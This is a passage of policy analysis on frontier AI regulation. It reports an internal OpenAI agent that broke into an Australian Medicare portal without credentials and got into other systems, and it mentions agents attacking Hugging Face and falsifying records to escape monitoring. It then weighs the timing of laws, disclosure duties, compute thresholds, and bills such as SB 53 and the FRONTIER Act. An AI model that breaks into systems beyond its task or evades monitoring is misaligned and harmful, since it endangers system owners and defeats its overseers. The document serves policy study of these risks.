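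Their plan would have removed the worst feature of the pause, that no general rule could go ahead until the last review was in. But parliament might have had to rewrite its definitions once the reviews were complete. The framework law was for high-risk AI, so its value against frontier dangers would have depended on whether "high-risk" included a model that nobody outside its developer was using.

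### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was working on a request to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare and welfare payments.

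There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The agent also got into three other systems that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian.

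OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It then wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that staff check that inbox only once a day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
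| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. He commissioned a review from his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), and several other agencies. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, because officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but none for an incident like this, and so were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review concluded that competition pushes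 companies to build capable systems quickly, and that regulation should give them an equally strong reason to build safe ones.

### The return to legislation

Albanese had changed course on AI law two months before he heard about the breach. On 15 July, he created an Office of AI in his department to design a national AI standard and turn it into law (PM&C's *Office of AI*). Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* describes the plan as a significant change of policy. The breach therefore cannot be why the government returned to legislation, though it may well be why the legislation now covers frontier safety.

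The July plan was mainly about other things, promising rules on the energy and water that large data centres use, and copyright protection for Australian creators. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* criticised Albanese's speech for ignoring the danger to cybersecurity in the same week that OpenAI admitted two of its models had broken out of a test. A week later, ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. According to Fraser (2026), these included online services' duty of care to users, privacy, safety at work, and government use of automated decisions. His examples did not include a developer's conduct inside its own laboratory.

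In September the government published PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on data centres and AI training in Australia. Neely notes that it proposed safety conditions for frontier training, including a duty to report incidents. Conditions on training in Australia would have done little about an agent that OpenAI was running abroad.

On 10 November, Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers that would reach further. Bot Mutiny lists them:

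- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new safety regulator would enforce the duties, while the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including to consider mandatory reporting with a time limit and to explore protections for developers that come forward, since a company may stay quiet if it expects its report to be used as evidence against it.

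The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop that harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable, arguing that AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt them.

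None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation to parliament in 2027. Ministers have yet to define "rapidly" or decide whether to create the new offence. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to test these models. Draft bills on privacy and on online services' duty of care are also pending.

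When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed law, Albanese did not answer directly.

### What earlier rules would have changed

The guardrails would probably not have prevented the breach even if parliament had passed them in 2025. They were meant for AI in high-risk settings, and research into medical spending is not an obvious example. Parliament might have extended them to all general-purpose models, but OpenAI had not released this agent, and a duty to test a model before release does little when the model causes trouble during training. OpenAI needed better containment and closer monitoring of its internal runs. The first of the November duties deals with that directly, although Australian officials would find it hard to inspect a laboratory in another country.

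A reporting duty would have made more difference, but it would have removed only part of the delay, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. If the law had given OpenAI three days from when it knew of the breach, and it learned on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. That is 26 days sooner, but still 57 days after the agent got in. To shorten the first 54 days, the law would have had to require OpenAI to monitor its agents as they worked. OpenAI might also have argued that it did not "know" of the breach until it had checked what the agent had done, so the drafters would need to specify when the three days begin.

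The agent did little damage, but those 26 days mattered because OpenAI knew about a flaw in the portal and the people responsible for the portal did not. The flaw let an outsider run instructions on the server without a password, and anyone else who found it in August could have used it.

A legal duty would presumably also have named an official to contact, which would have saved the roughly day and a half that the email sat unread. Most of the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office went on checks and briefings inside the government, which no law on AI companies would have shortened.

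The pause on the guardrails therefore did little harm in this case, but the reasoning behind it is harder to defend. The Productivity Commission was right that existing law covers many ordinary uses of AI, and the health review supports that view. But the Commission applied the same approach to frontier models, where a review that starts from known uses is least likely to find the danger. If officials had started from threats, as Good Ancestors did, they might have asked what happens when an AI system breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Burke's remark suggests that the criminal law did not clearly cover this.

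The commission's defenders can say that events overtook it and that waiting worked. In August 2025 no AI agent was known to have broken into an Australian government system, and the commission had always said that governments should act once real risks emerged. When one emerged, it caused minor harm, and ministers announced a response within two months of learning about it.

It worked because OpenAI went back through its records and chose to tell Australia what it found. Otherwise, ministers could have gone on believing that the risk was hypothetical. The Gradient Institute had questioned the commission's assumptions nine months before the breach, so the weakness in the advice could be seen without hindsight. A government that plans to wait for evidence has to make sure the evidence will reach it, but none of the commission's three draft recommendations on AI would have required developers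 to report anything.

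## Waiting for evidence and the cost of delay

Australia's pause did little harm because the first serious incident happened to be minor. A government deciding today whether to wait can't count on the same luck. It has to weigh what it would learn against what might go wrong in the meantime, and consider how hard an unnecessary law would be to repeal. Premise 4, that the harm from waiting outweighs the value of what is learned, is true only in some circumstances, and simple arithmetic helps to identify them.

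### Four ideas about timing

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma doesn't show whether acting too early or too late is worse.

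The precautionary principle offers an answer, in a weak and a strong form. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay without requiring any particular measure.

In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, adopted a strong form of the precautionary principle, under which whoever wants to carry on a risky activity has to show that it is safe. A strict reading would keep a frontier model off the market until its developer had proved it harmless, which no developer can do at present. Critics reply that the strong form forbids too much, because bans also carry risks and nobody can prove that refusing a useful tool is safe. Most arguments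 for frontier laws need only the weak form.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has value when one option is irreversible and more information is on its way. Suppose a government can dam a valley, and the dam would be worth 100. The untouched valley is worth either 40 or 140, with even odds, and a study will settle which. The valley is worth 90 on average, so a government that had to choose today would build. If it waits for the study, it can build and get 100 when the valley is worth 40, and leave the valley alone when it is worth 140. Waiting is therefore worth 120 on average, against 100 for building now, so the government should wait if the delay costs less than 20.

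Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delaying whichever step is harder to undo. Opponents of early AI law can use it, since a government that hasn't legislated can still do so later. But Parliament can also repeal a statute, even if it is reluctant to, while nobody can recall an open-weight model or reverse a pandemic. The argument may therefore support an early rule that holds back a dangerous release until people know more.

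Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so early rules may be useless or harmful, and late ones may leave people exposed. Collingridge worried that waiting would let a technology become too entrenched to control. But the evidence dilemma would remain even if AI stayed easy to control, because a disaster could happen while officials waited for data.

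### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that frontier AI is dangerous. If it is, the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent a year, and a disaster causes a loss of 10,000 units. If it isn't, there will be no disaster. The expected loss is 10 per cent of 5 per cent of 10,000, or 50 units a year.

In a hypothetical case, a rule would halve the danger from AI and cost 10 units a year, and in two years everyone would know whether AI is dangerous. If it is, a government that had waited would adopt the rule then, and one that had acted early would keep it. The only advantage of acting early would be two years of protection, worth 25 units a year, or 50 in total, compared with a total cost of 20.

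This assumes that parliament repeals the law as soon as AI proves safe. If the law instead stays in force for eight more years, it causes a further loss of 80 units in the 90 per cent of cases where AI is safe, or 72 on average, and waiting becomes the better choice. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless parliament renews it, removes that average loss and makes early action the better choice again.

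| Early rule | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the danger and expires if AI is safe | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Halves the danger but lasts eight needless years if AI is safe | 50 | 92 | −42 |
| Cuts the danger by a tenth and expires if AI is safe | 10 | 20 | −10 |

A rule that cuts the danger by only a tenth isn't worth passing, even with a sunset clause. Supporters of early legislation therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that the law would work.

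Each needless year of the strong rule loses 9 units on average, so waiting would have been better if the rule outlasts its purpose by more than about three years. With a sunset clause, acting early is better than waiting if the chance that AI is dangerous is above 4 per cent. If the law would last the full eight needless years, the chance has to be above about 17 per cent. Two people who both put the chance at 10 per cent could therefore disagree about legislating now if one trusts parliament to repeal a bad law and the other doesn't.

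The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments keep some of the powers they take on in an emergency. This is a reason to distrust governments with new powers, but it also counts against waiting. A parliament that legislates in the weeks after a disaster may well write a harsher law than it would have written calmly, and that law could be just as hard to repeal.

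The example makes waiting look better than it is by assuming that the answer arrives after two years whatever the government does. In practice, the companies hold much of the evidence.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that AI policy had to rest on empirical evidence and science. That December Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors made a milder demand the same year, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies.

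In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, patched Bing Chat after it began threatening users in February 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A researcher can quickly check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is much harder to find. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

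They also compare demands for more evidence with the way tobacco and oil companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They complain that five of the 2024 call's 17 authors had business ties that the article did not disclose, including a senior research post at Meta.

The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to ask who pays for research, but it does little to show that AI is dangerous. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it. Nobody had comparable evidence of AI catastrophe in 2024. Research can also be biased toward finding danger, since a group that raises money by warning about AI has a reason to look for alarming results. Casper and colleagues say little about this second kind of bias.

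Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers can do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. A process rule governs how developers work, like the requirement to print nutrition facts on a packet. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. They think ignorance is a reason to hurry with process rules, because others can learn from the findings that developers have to record and report.

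They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models with the government, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while the UK had adopted one by setting up AISI.

The distinction matters in the earlier calculation, where the weak rule cuts the danger by a tenth and costs twice what it gains. Suppose the rule also makes developers disclose enough for officials to learn whether AI is dangerous after one year instead of two. In that year, the rule prevents 5 units of expected loss and costs 10. If AI proves dangerous, the government can then adopt the strong rule a year sooner, which is worth 25 units on average and costs 1. With disclosure, the weak rule therefore gains 30 units in total and costs 11.

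Disclosure might not produce the answer sooner, but on these numbers the weak rule is worth passing if the chance that it does is slightly more than one in three. There is no such chance if nobody reads the reports that companies file.

Some developers may resist disclosure because they fear it will lead to stricter law. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers, as should happen in evidence-based policy. That answer should satisfy voters, but it won't reassure a company's lawyers. The paper itself quotes legal advice that warns engineers against describing a product's dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. A duty to keep records would prevent companies from writing nothing down, but it can't make the records candid, which is one reason to want outside assessments as well.

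### How far the two sides agree

Bommasani published a fuller version of his call in July 2025, this time with 19 co-authors and a statement of their business ties. One co-author, Arvind Narayanan, had argued a few months earlier that governments should treat AI as normal technology. Bommasani and his co-authors warned that people had used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, as with tobacco and fossil fuels.

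Most of its recommendations were meant to produce evidence. The co-authors wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers acting in good faith, who often have to break a company's terms of service to find out how easily its model can be misused. Casper and colleagues could have endorsed nearly all of this. They dismissed the four broad milestones in the 2024 call as "unworkably vague", but the 2025 version was much more specific.

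The two groups still differ on how to judge a substantive rule. Bommasani and his co-authors would ask about marginal risk, such as how much more a would-be poisoner can learn from a chatbot than from a search engine. This is a sensible question about a model that already exists. Casper and colleagues point out that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculation, so a government that insisted on measuring it first might never act on a model still in development.

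California has tried to build on the common ground. Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and legislators cited it in the text of *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law mainly about disclosure. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

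Newsom's two decisions are consistent if one accepts the distinction between substantive and process rules. He had asked for evidence before strict regulation, and SB 53 is a way to get some.

### Five years in Brussels

A government that waits for evidence also has to wait for its own legislature. The EU's AI Act shows how long that can take.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act |
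| March 2024 | The European Parliament passes it |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Start of most duties for high-risk AI, under a postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 |
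| August 2028 | Start of duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, under the same proposal |

More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act and the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The high-risk duties, the main part of the original plan, were due to begin in August 2026 for most systems and a year later for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. The Commission proposed postponing these duties partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

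Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. At that pace, AI would advance nearly as much during a two-year delay as it previously did in four years.

Supporters of early law conclude that governments should start before the evidence is complete, and the calculation backs this up. Suppose a law takes five years to pass and bring into force, and everyone will still know after two years whether AI is dangerous. If a government starts drafting now and AI proves safe, it can drop the bill in year two and will have paid only for the drafting. If AI proves dangerous, the rule arrives two years sooner than if the government had waited. Starting early is still worth 50 units on average, but the average cost of the rule falls to 2, because the government keeps the bill only in the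 10 per cent of cases where it is needed. A slow legislature therefore lowers the average cost of starting early, as long as politicians are willing to abandon a bill they have spent two years defending.

The EU's slow pace also gave it time to fix a serious omission. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by intended use and set no specific duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the draft was still under negotiation, and legislators added a chapter on these models. If the EU had finished the law in a year, it would have regulated uses such as recruitment and exam grading but required little of the companies that now worry regulators most.

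Not every AI law takes five years. The EU had to get 27 member states to agree on a long statute covering many kinds of AI, while California agreed on a short law for a few companies only a year after the veto. A narrow law also leaves less to rewrite when technology changes, though it can still rely on a bad measurement.

### The 10²⁶ problem

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Legislators chose this measure because developers can estimate it before training and count it during training. It was also a reasonable guide to a model's ability when legislators wrote the law, since the most capable models had generally been trained with the most computing power.

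In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that undermine this link. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less.

Whether those models fall outside the law depends on whether Kaplan's figure and the law count the same stages of training. A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text, then improves it with methods such as reinforcement learning. If Kaplan had left out the later stages, the legal total might have been well above his figure. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material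 modification. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a clarification on Twitter confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages too. The two counts therefore seem to match, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models appear to be below California's threshold.

Adding up the computation from each stage can have odd results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the law's 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model. If the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on improvements a few months later, the total passes the threshold and the law covers the improved model, even if it is hardly more dangerous than before.

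California's law probably still applies to Anthropic. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that the company's largest models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and training one such model makes a company a frontier developer under the law. But some of the duties apply only to individual frontier models, and an equally capable model trained with fewer operations than that would not trigger them. A company that trained all its models efficiently enough to stay below the threshold could avoid the law entirely.

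Casper and colleagues defended compute thresholds for process rules. They accepted that computing power is a poor proxy for danger, but thought the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork for companies the law covered by accident, a risk they called "practically negligible". Kaplan's figures show the opposite error, where the law misses models it was meant to cover. That error is much more serious, because a government gets no reports on those models and may not realise that any are missing. Bommasani and his co-authors were more nearly right. In 2025 they warned against relying absolutely on training compute and asked for a set procedure to update whatever test a law used.

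Lowering the threshold would help for a while. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, so the EU's threshold would cover many models that California's misses. But training methods keep improving. The LessWrong commenter estimates that those introduced in 2026 achieve about as much as a threefold increase in computing power. If methods improved that much every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in the third year, which is below the EU's threshold too. A legislature that kept lowering its threshold in response would cover more and more small companies and university laboratories.

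### How an early law can stay current

Those who want to legislate now don't have to claim that they can pick the right number, because they can expect to get it wrong and include a way to correct it in the law.

California's law includes a review clause that requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's article appeared. This is good timing, but the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature might fail to pass the amendment needed to make them.

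A sunset clause forces a decision, but it can end a law too soon. In the illustrative calculation, the strong rule prevents 25 units of expected loss a year and costs 10, so officials should renew it if they have learned nothing after two years. Automatic expiry makes sense when there is evidence of safety, but not when evidence is merely missing, because a lack of evidence doesn't show that AI is safe. Parliament could make premature expiry less likely by requiring a published assessment of the evidence before the vote on renewal.

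Delegated powers are quicker. The EU's act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament and the member states can block but don't have to draft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. But officials can use such a power badly or not at all. A future Commission could raise the threshold until it covered hardly anyone, and British ministers have yet to use the power over AI safety that parliament gave them in 2026. A statute can limit how far officials raise the threshold by setting a maximum that only legislators may increase, but it is harder to make a minister act.

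Legislators could also base duties on what a model can do instead of on computing power. A duty might begin, for example, when a model can break into a well-defended network without help. This test would follow the danger more closely and cover efficient models as well as expensive ones. It would also allow the "if-then" rules that Bommasani and his co-authors recommend, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to a particular finding. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen if it does.

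However, somebody has to measure the ability, and this is becoming more difficult for skills used in AI research, according to METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A company can count operations while it trains a model, but it may not learn what the model can do until training is well advanced. By then, an agent may already be running inside the laboratory. If duties depend on test results, the company also has a reason not to test thoroughly.

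In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Laboratories would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in response, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a legislature that switched from operations to loss might soon have to revise its law again.

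A simpler solution is to regulate the company. A law could cover any developer of general-purpose models whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount, and apply to every model the company trains, including those it never releases. Accountants already measure both sums, and neither falls when training becomes more efficient. California partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a company must first pass the compute threshold. A law without that threshold would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, however little computing power was used to train them.

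Spending is probably a better test than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory may build powerful models for years before it sells anything. Either test would be crude and burden some large companies whose models pose little danger. That is tolerable for duties to keep records and report incidents, but much less so for a power to block releases, which would need some evidence about the model itself.

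Regulating only large developers does not address the risk of a small company building something dangerous cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law. If training costs keep falling, legislators may need that law sooner than they expected, and the reports they now receive from the largest developers could be their best warning of when they will need it.

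## What a binding law would require, and whether a weak one is worth having

A legislature that decides to act before the evidence is complete still has to decide what to demand of developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee offers a checklist in the ten gaps it found in Britain's arrangements in November 2026:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
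2. Officials have no legal right to examine a model.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what developers say about safety.
4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company are too weak.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers need not report incidents.
7. No official can restrict or halt a model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for a release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
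9. Liability is inadequate, and so are the means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The list is more useful for finding what a law leaves out than for judging how good the law is, since a statute can address a gap badly. The British government has so far covered only part of it. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI, and the committee's chair published the transcript (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham wanted humans to keep control of AI, developers to report incidents rapidly, independent experts to check how developers manage risk, and everyone to aim at the public good. He did not mention liability or whistleblowers, and he did not announce a bill. He called the principles the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

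### Six laws and bills

American legislators have gone into more detail. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would be the first federal law on frontier AI. In December it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. The table compares both proposals with the laws already passed.

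| Law or bill | Main duties on frontier developers | Can a government stop a model? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Yes. The Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days | No. Disclosure only | In force since January 2026 |
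| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | No. Disclosure only | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports | No. Mainly disclosure | Signed in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | All of the above types of disclosure, plus yearly audits and, for the largest companies, licensed verifiers | Yes. The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order | In a House committee |
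| Anthropic's draft | Assessment by outside evaluators, security and containment rules | Only by persuading a federal court | Not introduced |

The state laws require slightly more than disclosure. A developer in California has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer writes the framework, and no official can reject it for being too weak.

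The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, also needs a safety framework and an annual audit. A "very large" one, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, has to hire a licensed verifier as well.

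Both upper tiers require revenue, which leaves an odd gap. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, which requires no framework or audit. If it never released a model, its only substantial duty would be to report incidents.

The compute threshold has a similar problem. Kaplan's figures suggest that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below 10²⁶ operations, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. The emergency power also applies only to models above the threshold, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use it on a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it. This is probably the bill's worst flaw, and changing a few words would fix it.

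### How much risk is acceptable

The committee thinks government should decide what risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision. The FRONTIER Act is unusual in writing a test into the statute. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

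A test of this kind sets no upper limit on risk. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. Few people would accept those odds from a power station. The test also counts benefits without considering who gets them, and the people who gain from a model may not be the ones at risk.

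Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves this weighing to the developer, which has a strong incentive to release the model. The objection holds for the first decision. For very large developers, a verifier must then judge whether the safeguards meet the test, but the model may already be on sale by then.

### Access and independent checks

An outsider who can only type questions into a finished product will learn little about how it behaves without its safeguards or what it did during training. Good access means unfiltered versions of the model, internal records, and staff who have to answer questions. Some companies already allow this. Lorica (2026) notes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that Anthropic has given METR's researchers access much like an employee's. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw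 it, which is the committee's complaint about AISI's position.

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Officials would not usually test models themselves, though they could order an extra assessment at any time. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

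Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government can't write good tests into law because the tests go out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants competing organisations that improve their methods and are accountable for the results. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it allows this flexibility.

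The developer picks and pays the verifier, so a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Lorica compares this to the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them.

The bill does give verifiers a good reason to report problems. A verifier needs a federal licence, which it can lose if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how often officials revoke licences. They might hesitate to do so, because with only a handful of very large developers to assess, there may be few verifiers to choose from.

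Except in an emergency, the bill also allows a developer to carry on after choosing a fix that the verifier considers inadequate. When a verifier recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of the answer. The bill sets penalties for missing these steps but none for choosing an inadequate fix, though later regulations could make some fixes compulsory.

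The first assessments might not arrive until 18 months or more after the bill became law. Officials would have 180 days from that date to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier.

Secrecy is another problem. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could redact the public copy of an assessment to protect trade secrets or security, but the government could see the full version and challenge excessive redactions. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the bill, published in June, could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

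### Before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that applies only after a model's release would not have covered the attack. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The FRONTIER Act includes the same duty and extends the verifier's work to internal use. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Anthropic's draft does better here, with good provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. The EU's act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear whether it would cover such an incident.

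The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged their 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, far less than the three months between summaries. Officials can learn from regular summaries what kinds of work a laboratory is doing, but stopping an attack depends on the developer's own monitoring. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, regards rules on training security as the least controversial proposals. He would support requiring laboratories to watch for unauthorised activity by agents and regularly reassess their defences.

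Almost none of these laws makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, stressed that the June draft did not create a system of review before sale. The July bill doesn't either. A developer has to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases a model, but nobody has to approve them.

That matters most for open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a change that can require a new report, but the report could appear on the same day as the weights, when anyone could already have downloaded them. A law would need at least a waiting period between the report and the release to close the committee's eighth gap.

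### Reporting incidents

The value of a reporting duty depends on what counts as an incident. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither the breach of the Australian Medicare portal nor the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone. California could argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so raises the risk of catastrophe. It could cite Wijk and colleagues, who found agents falsifying parts of their own records, but a company's lawyers would have many counterarguments.

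The FRONTIER Act drops the condition about injury, so any loss of control of a frontier model is reportable. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it could not wait until it had finished investigating. If the bill had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have come about 26 days after the deadline. The maximum penalty is $1 million a day, so a delay of that length could have cost OpenAI about $26 million.

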